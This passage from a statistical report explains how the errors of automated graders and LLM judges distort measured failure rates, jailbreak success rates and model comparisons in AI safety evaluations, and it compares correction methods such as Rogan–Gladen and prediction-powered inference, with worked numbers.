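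A single prompt with the complete rubric, the simplest method, worked best overall. Its average error on the HarmBench replies ranged from 0.098 for GPT-4.1 to 0.146 for GPT-4o mini, or roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on the three-point scale. Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, had an error of 0.346. The report's headline figure of 9 to 25 percentage points is the improvement over baseline graders such as Prometheus, not the error itself.

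More elaborate methods often did worse. When a model rewrote the rubric before grading, the error rose to between 0.436 and 0.524. Four of the five graders had an error of 0.436 or 0.437. Giving every reply a 0 would produce a similar error, since people had judged about 45% of the replies harmful. The rewritten rubric may have led these graders to pass nearly every reply.

A grader's average error does not determine its sensitivity or specificity. If 100 of 1,000 replies deserve a 3 and the rest a 0, a grader that gives every reply a 0 catches no failures. A grader that scores all 100 failures correctly but gives a 3 to 100 harmless replies has the same average error, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 89%.

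### Other tasks and other kinds of text

A grader may do well on one kind of text and badly on another. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 1,250 prompts and their replies, using human labels for four kinds of harm, for a total of 5,000 decisions about prompts and 5,000 about replies. GPT-5 caught 92% of the harms in prompts but only 48% of those in replies. Its specificity was about 95% to 96% on both.

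Precision fell even further, from 82% on prompts to 23% on replies, partly because harm was rarer in replies (3% of decisions, compared with 17% for prompts). This alone would have cut precision to about 40% if GPT-5 had kept the error rates it had on prompts. Lower sensitivity accounts for most of the remaining drop. Nearly half of the errors on replies involved educational or explanatory text, which can discuss a dangerous subject without being harmful.

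False alarms can also cluster in one kind of case, which makes them easy to check. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used a judge to look for sensitive diagnoses in generated text. In a random sample of 300 outputs, the judge caught all 32 that a person found, but 19 of its 51 flags were wrong. Fifteen of those 19 were based only on symptoms, so the researchers had a person review every flag of that kind, over 1,000 in the model outputs alone.

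*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested whether models invent code, such as functions that don't exist. Its judge caught about 42 of 45 inventions and wrongly flagged five of the other 93 replies. The researchers first labelled all 138 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, then rechecked every label that disagreed with the judge. This can only raise the measured agreement, because labels that matched the judge's verdicts, including any shared errors, were not rechecked.

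Judges can also be too agreeable, accepting work that they should reject. In AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, 14 models judged feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

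### The error rates side by side

All the figures below treat a failure as the positive class. Many come from counts rebuilt from the published percentages.

| Study | Task | Grader | Reference label | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | Harmful replies | HarmBench classifier | Majority of three people, 596 replies | 97% | 84% |
| *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | Harmful replies | Three small prompted models | Same labels | 6–65% | 87–99% |
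| Said and Sani | Harmful replies, English and Hausa | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Two experts, 270 replies | 87% | 87% |
| *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* | Harmful replies to unusual inputs | Refusal rule and model judge | One person, 100 replies | 93% | 100% |
| Hu and colleagues | Harm in prompts | GPT-5 | Trained annotators, 5,000 decisions | 92% | 96% |
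| Hu and colleagues | Harm in replies | GPT-5 | Trained annotators, 5,000 decisions | 48% | 95% |
| *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* | Sensitive diagnoses | Model judge | One person, 300 outputs | 100% | 93% |
| *Refusing the Impossible* | Invented code | Model judge | People, disagreements re-examined, 138 replies | 93% | 95% |
| AICET | Invalid feedback on code | 14 models | Human annotation | under 25% | over 96% |
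| Ghafouri | Unsafe clinical actions | Six open models, full record | 416 planted faults, 193 correct runs | 71–96% | 86–99% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Harmful replies | Four classifiers | People, 6,642 flagged replies | not recoverable | not recoverable |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | Harmful replies | GPT-4o mini | Two people, 200 replies | needs the flagged rate | needs the flagged rate |
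| Dev and colleagues | Harmful replies, 0–3 scale | Five models | Votes of three people | not recoverable | not recoverable |

Sensitivity ranges from 6% to 100% and varies far more than specificity. The type of grader explains some of this variation, since the HarmBench classifier and the small prompted models differed in sensitivity on the same 596 replies. But knowing that a grader is a prompted model predicts little, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is one too and caught 87% of failures in its own test. The clinical study shows that the evidence available to the judge and the kind of failure also matter. Differences of a few points between rows may be due to chance or to who supplied the labels.

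The smaller differences in specificity matter too. At the rates in the table, the HarmBench classifier would catch 97 of the running example's 100 failures and raise about 16,000 false alarms. The most cautious clinical judge, gpt-oss 20B, would catch 71 and raise about 1,000.

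## How grader errors distort a failure rate and its confidence interval

The measured failure rate depends on how often the model fails and on the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If all three are known, a short formula gives the measured rate to expect on average.

### The formula for the reported rate

Suppose a share θ of a model's outputs are failures. The grader flags a share Se of these, which contributes θ × Se to the flagged rate. The remaining outputs, a share 1 − θ, are acceptable, but the grader wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of them. Adding the two contributions gives the flagged rate:

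p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

In the running example, this is 0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.0209. The measured failure rate is 2.09%, about 21 times the true rate of 0.1%. Epidemiologists have long used this equation for imperfect medical tests, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply it to model judges in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

The same equation can be written using Youden's J:

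p = (1 − Sp) + J × θ

As the true failure rate goes from 0 to 100%, the expected flagged rate rises linearly from 1 − Sp to Se. On average, the grader in the running example flags 2% of outputs from a model that never fails and 90% from a model that always fails.

The 2% floor matters when a fixed threshold decides a grade. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Its top grade, "Excellent", requires a flagged rate of at most 0.1%. With the running example's grader, a system that never failed would miss that grade because its flagged rate would be 2%. The next grade, "Very Good", requires a flagged rate no more than half that of a reference system. If the reference system truly failed 1% of the time, its flagged rate would be 2.88%, so the limit would be 1.44% and the perfect system would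 miss this grade too.

The formula can also show when published error rates don't fit the results. Maple and colleagues report that their automated evaluator missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses in a human-labelled set and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those rates held throughout the benchmark, the evaluator would have flagged at least 37.9% of responses, however few were unsafe. It flagged only 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of those to jailbreaks, so its false-alarm rate must have been much lower in the benchmark than in the labelled set. The labelled responses came from only 15 original requests, compared with 264 in the benchmark, and may have included fewer plain refusals, which are easy to grade.

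### The failure rate at which the errors cancel

False alarms raise the reported rate, and missed failures lower it. The two cancel when θ × (1 − Se) equals (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp), which happens at:

θ = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp)

For the running example's grader, this is 0.02 / 0.12, or 16.7%. The reported rate is too high if the true rate is below 16.7%, and too low if it is above.

| True failure rate | Reported rate | Reported ÷ true |
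|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 2.09% | 20.9 |
| 1% | 2.88% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 1.3 |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 46% | 0.9 |

At the crossover, the grader would miss about 1,667 failures in 100,000 outputs and wrongly flag about 1,667 acceptable ones, so the errors cancel and the total is correct. A reported rate that matches the true one is therefore weak evidence that the grader can be trusted on individual outputs.

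Two graders can give very different failure rates for the same outputs. Collot and colleagues tested two safety judges on 1,000 labelled outputs, of which 83 were violations. The first judge flagged 196 outputs and the second flagged 116, so the true rate was 8.3%, but the judges would have given 19.6% and 11.6%. Their crossovers, the true failure rates at which false alarms and missed violations cancel out, are about 38% and 15%. If a model failed 25% of the time, the first judge would therefore overstate the rate and the second would understate it.

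### Why a larger test does not help

The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of outputs. The table shows the interval for the running example, where the true failure rate is 0.1%, assuming the grader flags exactly the expected share of outputs.

| Outputs graded | Reported rate | Usual 95% interval |
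|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 2.09% | 1.20% to 2.97% |
| 10,000 | 2.09% | 1.81% to 2.37% |
| 100,000 | 2.09% | 2.00% to 2.18% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.09% | 2.06% to 2.12% |

All four intervals exclude the true rate, and the gap, measured in standard errors, grows with the size of the test. With 100,000 outputs, the true rate is 44 standard errors below the reported one. Grading more outputs reduces sampling error but does not change how often the grader is wrong. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* makes the same distinction, noting that systematic error would remain "even in an infinitely large study".

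*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* used a simulated judge to measure how often the usual 95% interval misses the true failure rate. The judge had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, with failure as the positive class. The simulation ran 10,000 tests of 1,000 outputs at each of 21 true failure rates from 0 to 100%. The interval almost never contained the true rate except at a few failure rates, presumably those near the judge's crossover of 25%, where the bias is small.

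An error of one percentage point in the estimate of the grader's specificity changes the expected number of false alarms by about 1,000 per 100,000 outputs, ten times the number of true failures in the running example. Correcting the reported rate with a labelled sample removes the bias on average, but the confidence interval must then also reflect uncertainty about the grader's error rates.

### No flags in 3,000 outputs

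A grader that flags no outputs may still have missed failures. Suppose a grader with perfect specificity flags none of 3,000 outputs. If the flagged rate were p, the chance of seeing no flags would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%, which is the usual 95% upper bound on the flagged rate.

The 0.1% is a bound on the flagged rate. With perfect specificity, p equals θ × Se, so the bound on the failure rate is:

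upper bound on θ ≈ 3 / (n × Se)

If the grader's sensitivity is 60%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.17%. To support a bound of 0.1%, the test would need 5,000 outputs without a flag rather than 3,000. At 48%, GPT-5's sensitivity on replies in the study by Hu and colleagues, the bound is 0.21%. At 6%, the lowest sensitivity for a prompted judge in the jailbreak study, it is 1.7%.

If a grader flags none of 3,000 outputs but its sensitivity is unknown, the result gives no upper bound on the failure rate. A grader that caught only one failure in 1,000 would have a 5% chance of flagging nothing even if all 3,000 outputs were failures. Testing more outputs doesn't solve this, because an even lower sensitivity could explain a clean result on the larger sample.

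The same problem affects tests that do produce flags. *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification*, by Evans, Guttman and colleagues, explains that the observed labels depend only on the combined flagged rate, so different sets of values that produce the same rate fit the labels equally well. All four rows below give the running example's rate of 2.09%.

| True failure rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
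|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | any | 97.91% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 98% |
| 2.09% | 100% | 100% |
| 20.9% | 10% | 100% |

A model that never fails would look the same as one that fails one time in five. To tell them apart, the team needs other information, such as reference labels for some outputs or well-founded bounds on the grader's error rates.

### When a single flag counts as a failure

The usual success rate for jailbreaks, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, counts a request once the grader flags any of the replies to it. This gives the grader many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the model refuses a request every time, and the grader wrongly flags each refusal with probability f. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in N replies is:

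1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm among the replies to a request is 9.6% for 10 replies and 63% for 100. With the running example's rate of 2%, it is 87% for 100 replies. A model that never complied with a harmful request could therefore be reported as having complied with most of them.

Real failures accumulate in the same way, so results based on different numbers of replies are not comparable even if the grader is perfect. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new method effectively had 392 chances per request, and the older one had one. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time. The published figures therefore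 don't show that the new method was better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 replies to each of 160 unaltered requests from an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Their judge flagged at least one reply for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same model, which used one reply per request, had reported 31%. Some of the "harmful" requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using dating apps, so many of the flagged replies may have been harmless.

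How quickly false alarms accumulate depends on whether they are spread evenly across requests. Suppose that 2% of requests draw a false flag on half of their replies and the rest never draw one. The average false-alarm rate is still 1%, but after 100 replies only about 2% of requests have been wrongly counted as failures, compared with 63% if the false alarms were spread evenly. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar pattern for judged successes when they made a model's replies more random. The success rate for single replies stayed at about 20% in most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose because more requests now had a small chance of success on each reply.

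A stricter rule can remove most of the false alarms. If a request counted as a failure only when the grader flagged at least five of its 100 replies, the 63% would fall to 0.3%, assuming the grader's errors are independent. But the test would then usually miss a request that draws a dangerous reply only once or twice in 100 attempts. Publishing the number of flags and replies for each request would let readers apply either rule.

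### Why differences between models shrink

When a grader has the same error rates on two models, its false-alarm rate adds the same constant to both flagged rates. Subtracting one rate from the other removes this constant and leaves:

p₁ − p₂ = J × (θ₁ − θ₂)

Collot and colleagues base their case for J on this relation. The reported gap is smaller than the true one, which statisticians call attenuation. The analysis goes back to Irwin Bross, who asked in 1954 how misclassification affects the usual significance tests. One example was a large mental-health survey that classified people by questionnaire because a psychiatrist could not examine them all. Evans and colleagues credit Bross with first showing that such errors can severely bias the reported proportions, and with investigating how they reduce a test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference.

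Modest error rates can considerably shrink the measured gap between two groups. *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) works through a case in which 10% of sick people are classed as healthy and 10% of healthy people as sick. These errors shrink the measured gap in disease rates to 80% of its true size. If the study also puts 10% of each group's members in the other group, and the groups are equally large, the gap shrinks to 64%. In AI testing, the equivalent of this second kind of error would be a logging error that attributes some outputs to the wrong model.

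In the running example, J is 0.88, so the gap shrinks by only 12%. Random variation in the number of false alarms is a larger problem because it can hide the gap. Suppose two models each produce 100,000 outputs, and one fails 100 times while the other fails 200 times. On average, the grader would flag 88 more outputs from the second model, but the standard deviation of that difference is about 65. A significance test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, a team would need about 423,000 outputs from each model, compared with 23,500 if the grader were perfect.

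Grader errors distort ratios even more than differences. The second model fails twice as often as the first, but the grader flags it only 4% more often. A developer that halved its model's failure rate from 0.2% to 0.1% would see little change in the rate measured by this test.

As with the choice of threshold, a higher J doesn't always make a gap easier to detect. The two judges that Collot and colleagues compared would preserve 61% and 49% of a gap, but the first raised nearly twice as many false alarms as the second. To detect a small gap between models that fail about 8% of the time, the two judges would need about the same number of outputs.

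Gullen and colleagues find "some comfort" in the fact that equal error rates cannot exaggerate a gap, and cannot reverse it if both rates are below 50%. They add that sampling variation can still make the observed gap larger than the true one. But a test that finds no significant difference may have lacked the power to detect one. Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues (1980), in *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology*, warn that low sensitivity and specificity can have a "catastrophic effect" on power.

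This reassurance doesn't apply if the judge's error rates differ between the models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compared two models on maths questions, where Gemma 3 was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. According to one judge's labels, Gemma 3 was 4.6 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 7.8 points. If the judge's error rates had been the same for both models, that result could only have happened by chance.

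### When an average hides a dangerous category

A single sensitivity figure can also hide a kind of failure that the grader almost never catches. Suppose the 100 failures in the running example are of two kinds.

| Kind of failure | Failures | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Insults | 90 | 89 | 99% |
| Instructions for poisoning someone | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All failures | 100 | 90 | 90% |

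The overall sensitivity is still 90%, but the grader misses nine of the ten most serious failures. If a new version of the model gave poisoning instructions five times as often, there would be 40 more failures but only about four more flags. Chance alone moves the total of 2,088 flags by about 45 in either direction, so nobody would notice the increase. The grader's overall sensitivity would also fall to 67%, even though it would detect each kind of failure at the same rate as before.

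Using the average would also make a result with no flagged failures look much stronger than it is. Suppose a test includes 300 requests about poisons and the grader, with perfect specificity, flags none of the replies. With the average sensitivity of 90%, the upper bound on the failure rate for these requests would be about 1.1%. With the correct sensitivity of 10%, the upper bound is about 10%.

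Real graders can have gaps this large. The benchmark's own grader in Ghafouri's clinical study caught 91% of the planted faults but never caught a skipped lab check. Accuracy can also vary sharply by subject. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Gemma 4 31B graded Gemma 3's answers with a J of 0.64 in maths and 0.18 in biology. The MLCommons benchmark had a similar problem with types of attack. Maple and colleagues left one attack out of the results because the evaluator could not grade it properly, and their human-labelled set had no examples of two attacks added later.

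Reporting sensitivity for each category would expose such gaps, but only if the calibration set contains enough failures of each kind. With 100 failures in the proportions above, only ten would be about poisoning. If the grader caught one of those ten, the result would be consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, so the team would know that the grader was poor at spotting these failures but not how many it was missing.

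## Correcting the failure rate with a labelled sample

A calibration set lets a team estimate how often the grader errs and correct the flagged rate. The oldest correction expresses the flagged rate in terms of the true failure rate and the grader's error rates, then solves for the true failure rate. It works well when the grader is good and failures are common. When only one output in 1,000 fails, it can require more human labels than counting the failures by hand.

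### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The flagged rate is p = (1 − Sp) + J × θ. Solving for the failure rate gives:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the running example, the flagged rate is 2.088%, and it would be 2% if the model never failed. Dividing the difference of 0.088 percentage points by 0.88 gives the true failure rate, 0.1%.

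The answer is exact only because the calculation uses the grader's true error rates. In practice, a team estimates sensitivity from m₁ labelled failures and specificity from m₀ labelled non-failures, and chance affects both estimates as well as the flagged rate. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J²

Each term is the variance of one measured proportion, multiplied by the square of how strongly the estimate depends on that proportion. A small error in sensitivity moves the estimate by θ/J times the error, and a small error in specificity moves it by (1 − θ)/J times the error. When θ is 0.1%, an error in specificity therefore moves the estimate 999 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity.

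Suppose the team has graded 100,000 outputs and has a calibration set of 100 failures and 500 non-failures.

| Source of uncertainty | Sample | Contribution to the standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged rate | 100,000 outputs | 0.051 points |
| Sensitivity | 100 failures | 0.003 points |
| Specificity | 500 non-failures | 0.711 points |
| Combined (root of the summed squares) | | 0.713 points |

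The standard error is seven times the failure rate, so the 95% interval runs from −1.3% to 1.5%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 percentage points would take about 100,000 labelled non-failures, even with an unlimited supply of graded outputs. At 57 seconds per label, that is about 1,600 hours of reading.

The team could get the same standard error without a grader by having people label about 4,000 random outputs and counting the failures. Direct counting takes much less work here because it has no false alarms to subtract.

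### Adjusted intervals and a pilot sample

The variance formula is unreliable in small samples. If a grader catches all 20 labelled failures, its estimated sensitivity is 100%, and the formula gives that estimate zero variance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adopts a remedy that Lang and Reiczigel proposed for disease surveys in 2014. Before calculating anything, the analyst adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts for each half of the calibration set, and about two flags and two passes to the counts for the test outputs. The method also shifts the centre of the interval slightly and limits the interval to between 0% and 100%.

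For the calibration set above, with 90 of the 100 failures and 10 of the 500 non-failures flagged, the adjusted interval runs from 0% to 1.3%. This excludes the raw figure of 2.09%, so the team learns that many of the flags were false alarms, but not whether the model fails less than once in 1,000 outputs.

In simulations, 200 labels were enough for the corrected interval to contain the true failure rate about 95% of the time at every rate tested, with the same judge for which the uncorrected interval almost always missed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. With a tenth of the votes used for calibration, the intervals contained each model's true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

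A better mix of labels can narrow the intervals. The paper suggests a pilot with about ten failures and ten non-failures to get rough error rates, followed by a split of the remaining budget. With failure as the positive class, its rule is:

m₁ / m₀ ≈ [p / (1 − p)] × √[(1 − Se) / (1 − Sp)]

In the running example, this gives about five labelled failures per 100 non-failures. The pilot is harder, because when one output in 1,000 is a failure, finding ten failures by random sampling means reading about 10,000 outputs. Reading that many would already give a direct estimate of the failure rate, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. A team can take failures from earlier tests or plant them, but the measured sensitivity then describes those failures and may not hold for others.

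*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also works out when the correction beats spending the same labels on a direct count. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and graded outputs are unlimited, the correction has the lower variance in large samples when:

θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

| Sensitivity and specificity | Failure rates at which correction beats counting |
|---:|---:|
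| 85% | none |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 98% | 2.2% to 97.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% to 99.9% |

A grader would have to classify about 99.9% of failures and 99.9% of non-failures correctly to break even at the running example's failure rate.

### Negative estimates and weak graders

The corrected rate is negative whenever the flagged rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. With 500 labelled non-failures, a single label can determine whether this happens.

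| False alarms among 500 non-failures | Estimated specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 98.2% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 0.10% |
| 11 | 97.8% | −0.13% |

About four in ten calibration sets of this size would contain 11 or more false alarms and so produce a negative estimate. Reporting a negative estimate as zero is reasonable, as long as readers don't take it as evidence that the model never fails. The upper end of the interval is the useful number. Averaging estimates that include these zeros across many categories of harm would overstate the overall rate, because raising the negative estimates to zero isn't balanced by lowering the high ones.

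The standard error of the corrected rate grows as J shrinks, so it is larger for a weak grader. For example, a grader with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity has a J of 0.2. If the model fails 40% of the time, the expected flagged rate is 48%, which is 8 points too high. Correcting it with 50 labelled failures and 50 non-failures gives a standard error of 25 points, so the uncorrected figure would usually be closer to the truth. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites a 2003 analysis by the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner showing that the correction can increase the average squared error. In the paper's biology test, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Because the correction divides by J, which could be zero here, the interval for Gemma 3's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

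The uncorrected rate is still untrustworthy. A team with a grader this poor would do better to count failures in the labelled sample.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the grader's flagged rate on outputs without human labels and adds the average of human label minus grader label over the calibration set, a random sample of outputs with human labels. It does not require estimates of the grader's sensitivity or specificity.

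PPI++, a refinement, starts from the human count and uses the grader only to adjust it:

θ = human rate + λ × (flagged rate without reference labels − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original PPI. Both flagged rates come from the same population of outputs, so the difference between them is zero on average and the adjustment introduces no bias for any fixed λ. The adjustment can reduce chance error from the labelled sample, because a sample with unusually many flags probably also contains slightly too many failures.

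Suppose people label 2,000 random outputs from the running example and find two failures, a rate of 0.1%. The grader flagged 50 of these 2,000 outputs (2.5%) and 2.088% of the unlabelled ones. With many graded outputs, the best λ is the failure rate among flagged outputs minus the failure rate among passed ones, about 4.3% − 0.01% = 0.043. The estimate is then 0.1% + 0.043 × (2.088% − 2.5%), or about 0.08%. The original PPI would add the whole difference, which gives −0.31%.

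Chen and colleagues proved that, with random labelling and large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen whenever the grader is imperfect but better than chance, and that PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as PPI. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ is at least as precise in large samples as any regular method that makes no further assumptions. Rogan–Gladen is less precise partly because it uses the labelled sample only to estimate the grader's error rates and does not use the number of failures in that sample.

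The difference can be large. In simulations with 60% sensitivity and specificity, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. Chen and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 4 with three rivals using human votes from Chatbot Arena, with 10% of the votes as the labelled sample and GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. These are the average widths of the 90% intervals:

| Method | Average width, percentage points |
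|---|---:|
| PPI++ | 27–30 |
| PPI | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that wide gives almost no information about which model people preferred. But the labelled samples had only 40 to 50 votes each, and the judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

These simulations used true rates from 10% to 90%, so they did not test rare failures. In the running example, a random sample of 2,000 outputs has a 14% chance of containing no failures. PPI++ then estimates λ as zero, and the usual formula gives a failure rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. In that case, the team should use the upper bound for a sample with no failures, which is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

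### How many labels a grader is worth

The benefit of PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between the grader's labels and the reference labels. With unlimited graded outputs, each human label does the work of 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels. For yes-or-no verdicts:

ρ² = θ(1 − θ) × J² / [p(1 − p)]

In the running example ρ² is 0.038, so using the grader raises the effective sample size by 4%, from 1,000 human labels to about 1,040. The same grader is much more useful when failures are common.

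| True failure rate | ρ² | Value of each human label |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 5.0 |

All these figures assume that people label outputs at random, and labelling more of the flagged ones, with suitable weights, can change them considerably.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that an unbiased method using only the judge's and the human labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − ρ²). It also shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are acceptable. Such a judge, which is no more accurate than the model it grades, can therefore halve the number of human labels at best.

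A grader that passed every output would agree with the reference labels exactly as often as the model's outputs are acceptable. The limit therefore applies to any judge that is right at least half the time but no more often than this useless grader. The running example's grader meets both conditions, since it labels 98.0% of outputs correctly and the model succeeds on 99.9%.

Even an excellent judge can be subject to the limit when failures are rare. A judge that caught all 100 failures in 100,000 outputs and raised only 100 false alarms would have 100% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, but it would still only halve the number of labels needed. According to Dorner and colleagues, PPI++ can reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most 2/ε when the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1. Cutting the labels to a tenth for a model that fails once in 1,000 outputs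 would therefore require a judge that errs at most once in 5,000.

High agreement with the reference labels does not guarantee a gain. A grader that flagged 100 of the 100,000 outputs at random would agree with those labels about 99.8% of the time and report the correct failure rate of 0.1%. Its labels would not help correct the failure rate, because they are unrelated to which outputs failed.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the best possible gain exceeded two only when strong models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below that.

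There are several ways around the limit. Judging may be much easier than doing the task, as when a judge only has to check whether an agent deleted a file. A team may have enough data to train a specialised grader. The proof also assumes uniform random labelling and an unbiased estimate, so it doesn't cover methods that accept some bias to reduce variance.

### Keeping the judge's score

Turning a score into a yes-or-no verdict discards information. The invented judge in the earlier table of thresholds matches the running example's grader at a threshold of 0.5, where the gain is 4%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases the gain to 29%, and using all the score bands in the table increases it to 31%. Nearly all the useful information is in the highest scores, where over a third of the outputs are failures.

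Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit a curve from the judge's score to the average reference label. They use isotonic regression, which lets the curve rise or stay flat but never fall. They then apply the curve to every output's score, average the results, and add a correction for the curve's average error on the labelled sample. A two-stage version can also account for answer length.

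The paper compared its calibrated scores with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, using the same number of reference labels for each method. Both methods produced intervals with close to 95% coverage, but the intervals averaged ±1.5 percentage points with the calibrated scores and ±13.5 points with Rogan–Gladen. The richer scores explain only part of this ninefold difference, because PPI++ on yes-or-no verdicts would also have given much narrower intervals than Rogan–Gladen. In the paper's larger test, the reference labels came from GPT-5, so those results show how closely a cheap judge can be made to match an expensive one.

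### Known ranges for the grader's errors

A team often knows something about a grader before labelling any outputs. For example, earlier audits might show that it wrongly flags between 1% and 3% of acceptable outputs. Neither Rogan–Gladen nor PPI++ provides a way to use this knowledge.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on the judge's error rates to maximum likelihood, a method that chooses the values that make the observed data most probable. The data are the four counts in the labelled two-by-two table and the numbers of flagged and passed outputs without reference labels. An algorithm adjusts the failure rate, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate together until the fit stops improving. In the constrained version, any error rate that leaves its allowed range is moved back to the nearest limit.

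Accurate ranges for the grader's error rates can make the estimate much more precise. If the team in the running example knew those rates exactly, its 100,000 graded outputs would carry as much information as about 3,800 human labels. Adding them to 2,000 human labels would reduce the standard error from 0.07 points to 0.04.

Wrong ranges for sensitivity or the false-alarm rate bias the estimate, and more data won't remove that bias. When failures are rare, errors in the false-alarm rate matter most. With the same 2,000 labels, fixing that rate at 2.1% instead of 2.0% would lower the estimate by about 0.07 percentage points, which is most of the true failure rate. An error of ten points in sensitivity would move the estimate by less than 0.01 points. Anyone who borrows a range from an earlier audit therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a point.

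In their experiments, Shen and colleagues set the ranges using 75% credible intervals from the labelled sample. This adds no outside knowledge and mainly keeps the estimates from straying when there are few labels. The average squared error fell by up to about 9% on toxic comments and on a set of safety-labelled replies, roughly the same reduction as 10% more labels would give. When they fitted the model separately to outputs on which the judge was more confident and those on which it was less confident, the reduction reached about 30% in the best case. Their mathematical analysis covers only fixed error rates, and they acknowledge that it does not cover using the same labels both to set the ranges and to fit the model.

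### When the calibration data differ from the test data

Researchers disagree about which method is safer when the calibration set doesn't match the outputs under test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favours Rogan–Gladen because sensitivity and specificity can stay the same when the failure rate changes. In its simulations, PPI became biased as soon as the calibration and test failure rates differed, but Rogan–Gladen did not. Landesberg and Narayan found the same when they compared Rogan–Gladen with their own method. When they changed the share of positive labels in the calibration set from about half to 30% or 70%, their method's estimate was off by 14 percentage points, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below one point.

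PPI can greatly overestimate the failure rate when the calibration set is balanced. If half of the labelled outputs are failures, the running example's grader would flag 46% of the set, four points too few. PPI would therefore add four points to the flagged rate of 2.09%, giving an estimate of 6.1% for a model that fails 0.1% of the time.

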